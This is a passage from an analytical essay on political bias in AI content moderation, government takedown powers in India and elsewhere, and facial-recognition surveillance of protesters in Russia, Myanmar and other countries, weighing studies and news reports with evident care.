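Researchers who cannot see removed posts can test the models instead. They can give a model the same comment twice, changing only a political cue, and see whether the verdict changes. Because the comment is the same, the result doesn't depend on whether the two parties behave equally well.

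In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentioning a political party makes models more likely to flag harmless comments as toxic. They used 5,000 reader comments from news websites, all of which human raters had judged harmless. They put a short phrase before each comment, stating that it came from a discussion about Democrats, Republicans or a neutral subject. Compared with the neutral phrase, mentioning Republicans raised the rate of wrong flags from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1.16 percentage points (58 extra mistakes), and mentioning Democrats raised it by 0.38 points (19 extra mistakes). For Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the increases were 1.06 and 0.18 points. For GPT-4 Turbo they were 0.16 and zero, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

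The phrase described the topic of the discussion, not the speaker's politics, so the extra mistakes would fall on critics of the Republicans as well as their supporters. All three models are also long out of date, but one finding may well still hold for newer ones. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes overall than the other two, but when Wang and colleagues asked the models to imagine the setting of each comment, its mistakes were the most strongly associated with politics, debate and conspiracy. They conclude that a lower rate of wrong flags does not necessarily mean less bias between topics. The same caution applies to Meta's claim that its models make fewer errors than human reviewers.

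Another experiment, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), tested how far instructions can bias a model by having six openly available models play imaginary people. Each model first answered a 62-question political quiz as up to 200,000 personas, and the researchers kept the 400 with the most extreme results. Playing these personas, the text models judged 10,000 statements, some hateful, and 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. The models that could read images judged 458 memes.

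Personas barely changed accuracy on the general statements. Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model, scored 80.8% with no persona and an average of 81.3% with one. The partisan effect appeared in the Reddit posts, all of which the dataset labelled hateful. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals when it played left-wing characters and 51% when it played right-wing ones. The order reversed for attacks on right-wingers, with 63% for the left-wing characters and 76% for the right-wing ones. The odds ratio divides the odds that a left-wing character flags a post by the odds that a right-wing character does, so 1 would mean no difference. It was 2.19 for attacks on liberals and 0.54 for attacks on right-wingers. A smaller Llama model did not show this reversal and flagged more of everything when it played left-wing characters.

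All of those Reddit posts counted as hateful, so the test measured missed violations but not wrong removals. The personas were also far more extreme than any instructions a platform would plausibly write. The result is still worrying for platforms that use language models as reviewers, because written instructions now partly replace training labels. A few lines of text changed which side's attackers the model let through, and a report of overall accuracy would not have shown the change.

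Models can be politically biased in what they promote as well as in what they flag. *Polarization by Default* (2026) audited language models that choose which posts to recommend. On X, the models over-represented left-leaning posts, although right-leaning posts were the largest group in the pool. Changing the instructions mostly did not remove the effect. The researchers inferred each user's politics from profile descriptions, which are a rough guide at best.

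The models in these tests leaned somewhat against the right without being told to. The same lean would help a left-wing government and hurt a right-wing one, so it doesn't consistently favor incumbents, and nothing in these studies suggests that anyone intended it. None of the studies tested a platform's own system, with its thresholds, exemptions and queues. *Polarization by Default* comes closest because it used real posts from several platforms, but its models only recommended posts.

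Audits of deployed systems could fill that gap, but they often test for other kinds of bias. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes fairness audits as tests of whether a system treats demographic or identity groups differently. One audit it cites covered 1,266 such groups. An audit like that could miss a bias against one of two parties whose supporters are demographically similar. The survey also repeats a warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model shapes moderation everywhere. If many platforms used the same model, an unintended bias would hurt the same party on all of them, rather than being partly offset by different errors on other platforms.

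### The No Kings suspension

When a complaint concerns a single account, outsiders can establish little because they have no sample to analyse. Meta's suspension of the No Kings account on 17 October 2026 is an example.

In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that its account disappeared at around 1:30pm Eastern time and became visible again at 3:03pm, when Meta admitted by email that it had been wrong to take it down. The coalition's staff could not get back into the account until 5:41pm.

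Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first explained the suspension just after 6pm, saying that the account had been too active. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, and had also livestreamed. The next day, Stone blamed an AI tool that used Claude, Anthropic's model, and said that the tool had been reading in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) quotes both statements. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) attributes the second explanation to a finding by Instagram's engineers.

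Companies often guess in the first few hours and correct themselves later, so the change is not suspicious in itself. But the second explanation is much harder to check. The coalition could compare the first with its own record of posts, but to check the second it would need Meta's traffic logs, the limit the traffic exceeded, and the number of other accounts that exceeded it.

All three kinds of error fit what is publicly known. A bot detector may have wrongly flagged one account by chance. The rule against bot-like traffic may also unintentionally affect protest movements more, because they concentrate their activity in a single day, while a government can spread its messages over months. Or someone at Meta may have wanted the account removed.

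The case for deliberate bias rests mostly on motive. Legum lists Meta's payments of $1 million towards Donald Trump's second inauguration, $5 million towards his White House ballroom and $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. Meta didn't answer Legum's question about whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. This is weak evidence, since companies often ignore reporters' questions. Five Democratic senators also asked Meta about contacts with the administration, and whether a person or an automated process had made the decision. IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings blackout* (2026) points out that their letter does not establish that the administration directed the shutdown.

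Legum also describes other errors that hit Trump's critics, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. This list can't show bias by itself, because Legum chose the cases by who was affected. Meta makes so many mistakes that somebody could probably compile a similar list for Trump's supporters. Showing bias would require comparing error rates, so the Brazilian prosecutors' claim that Meta's errors varied by candidate was potentially more serious.

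The Oversight Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why No Kings was not in the cross-check programme. Meta's explanations don't cover this point. A misfiring bot detector can explain why the account went down, but not why a national protest coalition lacked this protection two weeks before an election. People at Meta presumably left it out, by decision or oversight, well before the account went down.

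Stone said that an automated review restored the account after about an hour. The coalition said that it took about 90 minutes and that Meta acted only after an intense public backlash. If the coalition is right, a smaller group with the same problem might have waited much longer.

*AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general and 13 others challenged Meta's bot-traffic explanation in a letter of 26 October. They asked for much of the evidence that would help test that explanation: the enforcement logs, any contacts with the government or a political party in the previous 30 days, and how Meta's exemption lists treat Trump and his allies compared with civic groups.

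An auditor with the logs could compare No Kings with every other account that exceeded the same traffic limit that day. If Meta's software suspended all of them, the most likely explanation would be a faulty or badly designed rule. If it did not suspend similar accounts on the other side, the auditor would ask whether an exemption list had protected them and who had written it.

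## Government power to have posts removed

Meta's thresholds and exemption lists matter only while Meta is free to decide what happens to a post. A takedown order requires the platform to act regardless of the score its software gave the post. India, for example, has two overlapping legal powers for ordering removals and a national portal for using one of them. In October 2026, Delhi's police had hundreds of posts taken down during protests over how the country runs its elections.

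### India's two legal routes

Both powers come from the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 69A lets the central government block online content on a short list of grounds, including national security, public order, relations with foreign states and incitement to certain crimes. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes the normal procedure. A ministry or state sends a request to a designated officer, who chairs a committee that checks the request against those grounds. The officer should give the platform or the person who posted the content a chance to reply before it is blocked. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015 partly because of these steps.

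Two further rules let the government skip or hide most of these steps. Rule 9 allows blocking without notice in an emergency. Rule 16 keeps the whole process confidential, which can make it hard for users to appeal because they don't know what the order says. In early 2026, X sent an automated message to users whose posts the government had blocked, including posts critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The message said that X was "unable to provide additional information due to legal restrictions".

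Section 79 gives platforms a "safe harbour", meaning that they are not liable for what their users post. Section 79(3)(b) withdraws this protection if a platform leaves content up after an official has notified it that the content is unlawful. The notice is formally only a warning, so a platform could ignore it and defend the post in court, but it would be taking a large legal risk for a user's post that earns it almost nothing. The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* quotes a Meta employee who told the news site Newslaundry that the company has to comply or lose its safe harbour.

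This second route is much wider. It covers content that breaks almost any law, and the bodies that can use it include central ministries, state governments and police forces. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to act on a notice. Before that, they had 24 to 36 hours.

Under the rules, a notice must come from an officer of a prescribed rank and state its reasons, according to Civilsdaily, a study site for civil-service exams. For the police, that rank is deputy inspector-general, a very senior post. But The News Minute reports that the journalist Sachin Gupta said two notices about his posts, one of them about pilgrims blocking a highway, came from lower-ranking inspectors in two districts of Uttar Pradesh. When he asked senior officers in both districts, they said they knew nothing about it. If he is right, either the inspectors broke the rule or a more senior officer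 had signed the notices and forgotten. Gupta was able to ask because X had passed the notices on to him. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), the rules do not require anyone to tell the user, although a High Court held in October 2026 that notifying the user is essential.

### The Sahyog portal

The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre launched the Sahyog portal in October 2024 to send notices under Section 79(3)(b). The portal grew out of a Delhi High Court case about a missing child, in which the court found that platforms were slow to answer police requests. This account comes from *Content Takedown through the Sahyog Portal*, by the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), a digital rights group that opposes the portal.

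The Wire, an Indian news site, obtained the manual for officials who use it. An official picks a platform from a dropdown menu and enters the address of a post, or uploads a list of addresses in bulk. The official then selects one or more reasons why the content is unlawful. Attaching evidence is optional. If the platform doesn't respond within 36 hours, it receives a notice demanding an explanation, and 12 hours after that the official can upload a First Information Report, the document that opens a police case. (These stages date from before the three-hour deadline.)

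A platform can ask for more evidence or explain why it cannot comply. But the authorised officer judges the explanation, and if the officer rejects it, the platform is expected to comply. That comes close to the arrangement Coke condemned in the College of Physicians. The manual lists ministries, agencies and platforms as "stakeholders", but not the people whose posts are removed, and it provides for no independent review before removal.

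The Wire has its own dispute with the government, since Instagram blocked its account for about two hours in February 2026 after officials objected to a 52-second cartoon. But its reporting follows the manual's wording closely, and the government's defence does not really contradict it. According to SFLC.in, the government argued in court that the portal helps everyone by authenticating orders and speeding up the response. The Karnataka High Court accepted this argument in September 2025, and X has appealed.

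The Wire cites *Indian Express* figures of over 2,300 orders to 19 platforms in the portal's first year. SFLC.in had earlier learned of 179 orders through an information request. Of these, 81 went to Telegram, and most came from police officers. These counts understate the portal's reach because one order can list many posts.

### Which parts are AI and which are only fast

Most of this system is ordinary automation rather than AI-enabled enforcement. The manual describes Sahyog as a form with an inbox and a set of deadlines. A human official decides that a post is unlawful, and the software delivers that decision. Meta has linked its own systems to the portal so that it can act on orders in real time, but hiding a post whose address an official has supplied does not require machine learning.

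One small example suggests that the process can be mechanical. Instagram restricted a report by the news site Scroll about people whom security forces had injured with pellet guns in Kashmir, while the same report stayed up on Facebook and Threads, which Meta also owns. If Meta had judged the report itself, it would presumably have made the same decision on all three. Somebody probably listed only the Instagram address.

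Machine learning may be used before or after a removal order. Police could use a classifier to find posts to complain about. SFLC.in objected in July 2026 that a Delhi Police monitoring team was scanning platforms for "objectionable" content and sending notices, but the account doesn't establish that software chose the posts. Once a post is removed, a platform could use image or text matching to find copies. AI-generated content is also often the target of orders. The News Minute reports that more than 22,000 of the roughly 41,400 items Meta restricted in India in the second half of 2025 fell under court orders about AI-generated content featuring local politicians.

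Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. In late 2025 Meta restricted about 225 items a day, so one person could have reviewed each for a minute in under four hours. In early 2026 it restricted about 30,000 a day, which at a minute each would take more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A state or a company of Meta's size could do that, but it would be a large operation, and it is at least as likely that bulk lists and automatic matching account for most of the increase.

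Surya and Usmani suspect that Meta's own automated flagging is leading to removals, especially since protests by young Indians in May 2026. The government says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in's analysis found that most of what platforms took down after the May protests was political. Both claims could be true, because millions of scam advertisements could far outnumber a few thousand political posts. The political posts would still be the ones that matter to an election. Only a breakdown of takedowns by subject and requesting agency could settle the question, and the government did not answer a formal request for information about Sahyog notices.

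### The October 2026 protests

On 10 October 2026, opposition parties and the Cockroach Janta Party, a political pressure group, called a protest in Delhi to demand that Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, resign. A panel with a government majority had chosen him. According to SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), the groups complained of election irregularities and what they called the illegal removal of some 130 million people from the electoral rolls. Police detained thousands of people.

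Two days later, police sources said about 300 posts had come down. *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down* (Waje, 2026) reports that police said the posts spread rumours or stirred up unrest, and that they had asked X to remove misleading content about the protests. By 14 October, Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police takes down 500 protest-related social media posts* (2026) put the number at 500. Police said several of the posts came from accounts abroad, including in Pakistan.

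The police had some good examples to support removing posts quickly. They had already arrested a 24-year-old man for allegedly using AI to make and share a video of an officer sexually harassing a woman journalist at an earlier protest. The New Indian Express' *Delhi Police warns of action over fake claim of firing* (2026) describes a post claiming that officers had opened fire at opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's rally and killed five party workers. The post urged people to take to the streets and block Delhi. With angry crowds already in the city, a false report like that could get somebody killed within hours, and few people would want the police to wait for a court date.

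The examples concern only a handful of the hundreds of posts the power covered. The police have an obvious interest in posts about their own conduct. Women journalists had accused officers of sexual harassment at the protests, and investigators were handling those accusations separately from the fabricated video. An accurate post about the accusations would embarrass the police, as would a post of the fake video, and the same force decided which posts to report as unlawful.

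Delhi's police answer to the Home Ministry, not to the city's government. So the ministry that built Sahyog also controls the force that asked for these removals, and the ruling party controls the ministry. The protesters wanted to replace the man who will run the next elections, including those due in Uttar Pradesh and Punjab in early 2027. The police had a direct interest in the posts about their own conduct, and the government had at least an indirect interest in the protest as a whole.

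Neither interest proves selective enforcement, and one news report offers some evidence against it. The New Indian Express' *Delhi Police register 10 FIRs, arrest five over alleged assaults* (2026) reports that police arrested five people in connection with assaults on the protesters and identified more than 37 accounts for misleading content, including 17 purportedly linked to right-wing groups. A police force trying to silence only one side would be unlikely to announce that. But identifying an account is a much milder step than removing its posts, and the restrictions SFLC.in tracked in the same days affected journalists, opposition members and activists.

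An auditor could test the question with the same kind of sample that works for platforms, but nobody outside the police has the list of posts they monitored. Surya and Usmani report that only one of the Delhi police stations that received formal questions about takedowns replied.

### The forged police notices

Three weeks after the protests, somebody imitated the system with little effort. On 29 October, three groups that document online censorship, SFLC.in, the Internet Freedom Foundation and GeoBlockedIndia, received legal letters that claimed to come from the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party emerged. The letters told them to stop documenting the government's blocking orders. The News Minute's *Impostor posing as Delhi Police sought takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts* (2026) cites a finding by Scroll that the sender had probably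 created the email address six hours earlier.

On 31 October and 2 November, X received two notices in the name of a senior Delhi police officer, alleging that the groups had defamed the RSS. The second listed 40 web addresses, including the groups' entire accounts. Jha reports in *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked* that this notice also targeted posts by 16 other people who had commented on the affair. X forwarded both notices to the groups on 3 November.

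Nearly everyone believed the takedown directions were genuine. The News Minute reported that day that Delhi Police wanted to silence the groups. SFLC.in condemned the directions in a statement, and Amnesty International and the main opposition party disputed their legality. On 5 November the two larger groups went to the Delhi High Court. The next day, X's lawyer told the judge that the sender was an impostor, according to Reuters' *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups' accounts was fake* (2026). X had removed nothing and had complained to the police. The sender's identity remains unknown.

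The forgery worked for three days in large part because of secrecy. India has no public register of takedown orders, so the groups had nothing to check the notices against. SFLC.in wrote to the addresses on the notices, but the emails bounced. The police cyber unit didn't confirm or deny anything, and X gave no official answer. Bounced emails are a strong hint of forgery, and SFLC.in questioned whether the notices were authentic. But Indian social media users are used to orders that give no reasons and name no one to call, so an order without working contact details seemed less suspicious than it should have.

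The groups pointed out at once that the notices also had a legal flaw, because police in India cannot investigate criminal defamation without a magistrate's order. In a system where orders were public, such a basic mistake might have exposed the forgery. Here the critics took it for another unlawful order, which was a reasonable guess because the police had taken down 500 posts a few weeks earlier.

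The forgery came to light because X told its users. The rules the forger invoked gave X three hours to act and did not require it to inform anyone. If X had complied without telling the groups, they would have found their accounts gone and not known whom to sue. X may well have been suspicious anyway, but its investigation became public only because the groups had something to take to court.

A defender of Sahyog can fairly cite the forgery in the portal's favour. The impostor used an online form on X's website, and SFLC.in complained that X had no effective way to check who was asking, according to Dash (2026), *IFF, SFLC takedown notices were fraudulent, X tells Delhi High Court*. The government says its portal authenticates requests. X has resisted joining, and in August 2026 it asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring it to join, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat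 High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). A secure channel would have stopped this forger, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether a genuine order was lawful. Authentication also doesn't require secrecy, so the government could verify every order through the portal and publish it there too.

### Singapore, Turkey and Uganda

Other governments have settled the same questions differently, at least on paper.

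| | Who orders | Who is told | Who reviews | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Section 69A | Central government | The platform, and often not the user | A committee of officials | At once in an emergency |
| India, Section 79(3)(b) | Ministries, states and police | The platform | Nobody independent before removal | Three hours |
| Singapore, during elections | Senior civil servants in place of ministers | The recipient and the public | The issuing authority, then the High Court | By a deadline in the order |
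| Turkey | The telecoms regulator, at the request of the presidency or a ministry | The platform | A judge, after the removal | Four hours |
| Uganda, polling-station locator | The government (no office named) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets any minister order a correction or a removal when a false statement of fact harms the public interest. Once an election begins, ministers must hand these powers to senior officials, usually the top civil servants in their own ministries, so that ministers don't judge claims about the government during a campaign. This only partly solves the problem, because the officials worked for those ministers before the election and will probably work for them again afterward. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so officials are not used to the idea of working for another. During the 2020 campaign, the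 officials ordered corrections to claims by opposition politicians.

The usual remedy in Singapore is milder than India's. The post stays up with a notice that links to the government's version, so voters can read both and see that the government has intervened. A wrong correction does less damage than a wrong removal and is much easier to spot.

Turkey's 2022 disinformation law made publicly spreading certain kinds of false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the penalties for platforms that ignore removal orders. These penalties can include slowing a platform's service until it is nearly unusable. An older internet law governs the orders. In urgent cases, the head of the telecoms regulator, whom the president appoints, can order content blocked within four hours. The regulator must send the order to a judge within 24 hours, and it lapses unless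 the judge confirms it within another 48 hours.

That is a stronger formal check than anything in India's second route, but Turkish free-speech groups complain that the judges approve orders almost automatically. In practice, the penalties matter more than this check. In May 2023, two days before Turkey's presidential election, Twitter restricted access in Turkey to several accounts and about 400 posts. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the whole service would otherwise have been slowed down. If the company had kept objecting to the orders, millions of voters would have been cut off over the election weekend.

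Mail & Guardian's *Elections and power in the digital age* (2026), an opinion article by an African research institute, describes an online guide to polling stations that a group of citizens built before Uganda's 2026 vote. The guide was more detailed than the electoral commission's own, and the government shut it down and arrested the developers. The article doesn't mention a stated reason, a legal power or a right of appeal. Mistakes that might send people to the wrong place could have been an honest reason to shut the guide down, but correcting them would not normally require arresting the developers. The case involved neither a post nor AI, and a government willing to arrest developers can suppress election information without AI.

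### Deepfakes on the eve of a vote

Deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, offer the easiest argument for letting governments have posts removed quickly. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, an audio clip spread online in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip appeared during a legal silence period before the vote, when campaigning and media coverage were restricted, which made it hard to rebut. Nobody has shown that it changed the result, but a more convincing clip could change a closer race, and a removal procedure that takes a week would be too slow to prevent that.

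Platforms are not obviously a better choice than governments either. They answer to shareholders, often in another country, and the *Mail & Guardian* article points out that they moderate African languages badly, so harmful posts circulate while lawful ones may be removed. An elected government at least has to face its voters. A state that can prosecute a newspaper for inciting a riot might also reasonably want some power over a post that incites one and reaches more people.

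A deepfake posted shortly before a vote is dangerous because voters have no time to learn that it is false, but a wrongful removal at that point is dangerous for the same reason. If an official labels a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe as a deepfake and orders its removal, voters will not get it back until after they have voted. AI gives governments an excuse for such removals, because it has made it plausible that any embarrassing recording is fake. Elected governments' accountability to voters is also least reassuring here, since a removal order may affect the vote that is supposed to hold them to account.

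The short deadline is easier to defend than the rest of the Indian arrangement. Three hours would be reasonable for a fabricated recording of a candidate, or a false notice that polling has moved, if somebody without a stake in the contest gave the order. The same deadline is much harder to justify for a satirical post about legislation. Surya and Usmani describe one such case, in which the IT ministry blocked a film critic's joke about a regional party's position on a bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies. SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders connected with that bill alone. The joke did not threaten to start a riot, and courts trust office holders least on questions such as how seats in parliament are shared out.

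Secrecy is even less useful for stopping deepfakes. Officials who block a fake recording just before a vote have strong reason to announce the block, because people who have already heard the recording need to know it was fake.

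## Surveillance of opponents and voters

Takedown orders change what voters can read, but cameras and databases affect voters more directly because they can influence who dares to join a rally and who is still on the electoral roll on polling day. Governments justify these systems with aims few people would reject, such as catching wanted criminals and keeping ineligible people from voting. Some governments have also used them against people simply for opposing the government.

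### The decision to attend a rally

A simple model of deterrence treats going to a rally as a bet. A person attends if

*B* > *p* × *C*,

where *B* is what attending is worth to them, *p* is the chance that the authorities will identify and punish them, and *C* is the cost of the punishment.

*The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, quotes a court record about a woman fined 50,000 roubles ($540) for "discrediting" the army. Suppose everyone at an anti-war rally risks the same fine. If police identify and fine one person in 1,000, the expected cost of attending is 50 roubles. If they fine one in 50, it rises to 1,000 roubles, although the law and the fine are the same. Anyone who valued the rally at more than 50 roubles but less than 1,000 would then stay at home.

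Facial recognition can also remove the protection of being in a large crowd. Suppose officers going through photographs by hand can identify 100 people. Each person's risk of being identified is one in 10 in a crowd of 1,000, but one in 1,000 in a crowd of 100,000. Software that recognises one face in 50 can do so in a crowd of any size, so it would identify 2,000 people in the larger crowd. The police may not have the officers or the courts to punish them all, but they can choose to punish only the organisers.

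Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they face. People must have heard of a surveillance system for it to deter them, but even a broken camera can deter those who think it works. The result may be a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful protest because they fear being identified or punished.

The model leaves out anger, which can make protest more attractive after a heavy-handed arrest. It also fits some people badly, such as Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee who stood alone in central Moscow in May 2022 with a poster against the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reports that police detained him twice in one day later that month, and again in June, August and September. Even after the May detentions, he handed passers-by badges reading "No to War" in June.

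### Moscow's Sfera system

Police told Chernyshov that the metro's facial recognition system had flagged him because of his activism. Many other detainees heard the system's name, Sfera ("Sphere"), from the officers who stopped them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes Sfera as a way of paying fares, but Moscow's transport department calls it a video analytics system. The metro uses facial recognition for both payment and security.

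Cameras photograph passengers at the gates, and software compares their faces with a database. When it finds a match, an operator alerts the police. The woman fined 50,000 roubles was on a Sfera list for taking part in a rally. On 22 August 2022 an operator texted two officers that she had entered a station, and they asked her to leave her train. Another court record describes an alert at 19:44 on 30 September about a man resembling someone on the list. Officers caught him on the platform two minutes later. Police had been watching for him since the afternoon of 21 September, the day President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation.

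At first, Russian police mainly used cameras to trace people after protests. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. In some cases, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, officials compared camera images with passport photographs. About 90% of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* describes at least one case in which police detained a man based on images of him wearing a medical mask.

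After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police began to detain people before protests. OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions of Moscow residents, made on days when the authorities expected trouble, whether or not anyone had planned a protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* says in one passage that these people were detained for participating in protests. According to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, police detained 37 people on Victory Day, 43 on Russia Day, 41 on National Flag Day and nine on the day after the mobilisation announcement, which accounts for 130 of the 141 detentions. By August 2023, OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used facial recognition against dissenters.

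Preventive detention deters people from protesting and also physically keeps them from attending a rally while they are held. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, including a man on his way to the theatre with his wife and children. The police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. Seven said officers told them the purpose was to stop them protesting. At least 12 signed a document before their release, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning.

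The software seems to have recognised most of these people correctly. Fewer false positives would not have helped them, because the abuse was in choosing whom to put on the list. International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes the detention of Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the news outlet SOTA, on Russia Day in 2022. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him, not why. SOTA later worked out that the system had used a photograph from SOTA's post about his release from an earlier detention. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reports that police told some of the others detained that day that their names were on a "Russia Day bulletin".

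An officer who might refuse to arrest a reporter for his work can respond to an alert without knowing the reason for it, so whoever writes the watchlist needs less cooperation from police on the ground. Police can also use records from one detention to make another. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022), a woman said that the system had recognised her from a photo police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. By then, police were also using the metro's cameras to find men and hand them draft papers.

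People on the list have had little success finding out why they are there. Detainees had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help by the end of 2022. Moscow's transport department refused to tell a court the legal status of people on the Sfera lists, arguing that the case was really an attempt to obtain technical information. In every case OVD-Info knew of, the lower courts refused to find the detention unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of another protester, Nikolai Glukhin, by using facial recognition against him, but Russia no longer complies with the court's rulings.

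Officials justify Sfera as a way to fight crime. In Vesti's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, a state media report of August 2026, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, says that Sfera now operates in 60 regions and helped police detain more than 30,000 criminals on the federal wanted list in a year. He also credits modern technology with helping to make car theft rare in Moscow. Much of this may be true, since a system that can find protesters in two minutes can also find car thieves. But the figure of 30,000 is hard to interpret, because police also told Chernyshov that he was on a wanted list.

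When he gave those figures, Sobyanin had a direct interest in the September 2026 parliamentary election because he was leading the list of United Russia, the ruling party. Vesti tagged the story as campaign material. The city government he runs operates the cameras, which gave him considerable control over a tool that could keep his opponents off the streets.

Shedov, Beilinson and Hart's *Repression Around Russia’s Duma Election* counts only 18 detentions during the campaign and vote, compared with 135 around the 2024 presidential election. The drop could mean that the authorities had become milder, or that few people were still willing to protest. Shedov and colleagues think the authorities had already invested heavily in suppressing participation, and had kept the anti-war party Yabloko and several independent candidates out of the race. Golos, the main independent election monitor, had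 also shut down in 2025, so some incidents may have gone unrecorded. Detention counts are also a poor measure of deterrence, because effective deterrence leaves fewer people to detain.

### Six systems in six countries

Systems like Sfera also exist outside autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, tests whether the features that make an AI system useful for authoritarian control differ between types of government. The researchers expected them to differ. They followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and present state.

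| System | Where and what for | One weakness in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | US, reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches |
| Live facial recognition vans | UK, finding suspects in public | Operators decide what use is proportionate |
| Slimme Check | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza, identifying targets for Israel's army | Analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target |
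| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China, policing Uyghurs | Arbitrary signs of criminality |
| Sfera | Moscow, recognising faces in the metro | Police are exempt from limits on biometric data |

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, there was no clear pattern by type of government. Democracies and autocracies both had systems that pooled data from many sources, reused civilian records for policing, or left gaps in the law. The systems also did not need to be very advanced. In Xinjiang, the cameras were sophisticated, but the decisions made from their data relied on simple rules.

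Sania and colleagues also compare centralised systems, which a government controls directly, with fragmented ones. Sfera and the Xinjiang platform are the most centralised, and few people outside the leadership can veto their use. Flock is the most fragmented, with cameras in more than 6,000 US cities and data owned by local customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations. No single official can turn such a network against an opposition party, but it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse, and the company cannot detect abuse by its users. Federal agencies have got around state laws on licence-plate data through informal sharing with local police.

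The study calls a safeguard symbolic if it exists on paper but doesn't constrain anyone. Israel's army said that analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law and its own rules, but investigative reports found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was male. Flock's search log has a similar weakness, since an auditor can't tell a proper search from an improper one if both entries give the same vague reason. A rule that a human must approve every match would offer little protection at a rally unless someone checked how long the approvals took and how often reviewers rejected a match.

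Six cases are too few to show how common these problems are, and the systems differ greatly in purpose and harm. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, which probably favours those that journalists had already investigated. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later work, an approach that will find something worrying in almost any country.

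Their own evidence suggests that the type of government matters more than the main finding implies. Independent evaluators, working with local officials, tested only two of the systems, the British vans and Slimme Check. Amsterdam abandoned Slimme Check after audits found bias, and it is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. Democracies may build systems with the same flaws as those in autocracies, but be more likely to discover the flaws and stop using the systems.

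### Myanmar's checkpoints and Uganda's cameras

Myanmar's generals, who took power in a 2021 coup, had a direct interest in the outcome of the election they held in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Their main tracking tool is the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System, a network of terminals at checkpoints, hotels and transport hubs. Officials use it to check people's national registration numbers against criminal records, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar elections draw attention to its digital surveillance record*. The system also includes facial recognition.

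The best evidence that the authorities used the system comes from Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, which reports that it apparently identified at least 1,657 people for arrest from March to May 2025. According to a security specialist in Myanmar, automated matching of names, numbers and faces seems to have contributed to the arrests. It is unclear how many depended on matching a face, since an ordinary database search for an identity number would be enough to catch a wanted person who showed their own card at a checkpoint. The arrests came at least seven months before voting began, so they are evidence of what the system could do, but not of how the authorities used it during the election.

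The military has more surveillance technology than it has been documented using. By late 2023, it said it had digitised more than 52 million biometric identity records, nearly one for every inhabitant. It also has cameras from the Chinese companies Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua. But Fulcrum reports that these systems are not fully integrated, and that the authorities still rely heavily on informers and hand-compiled watchlists. During the election period, they also stopped people in the street and made them unlock their phones.

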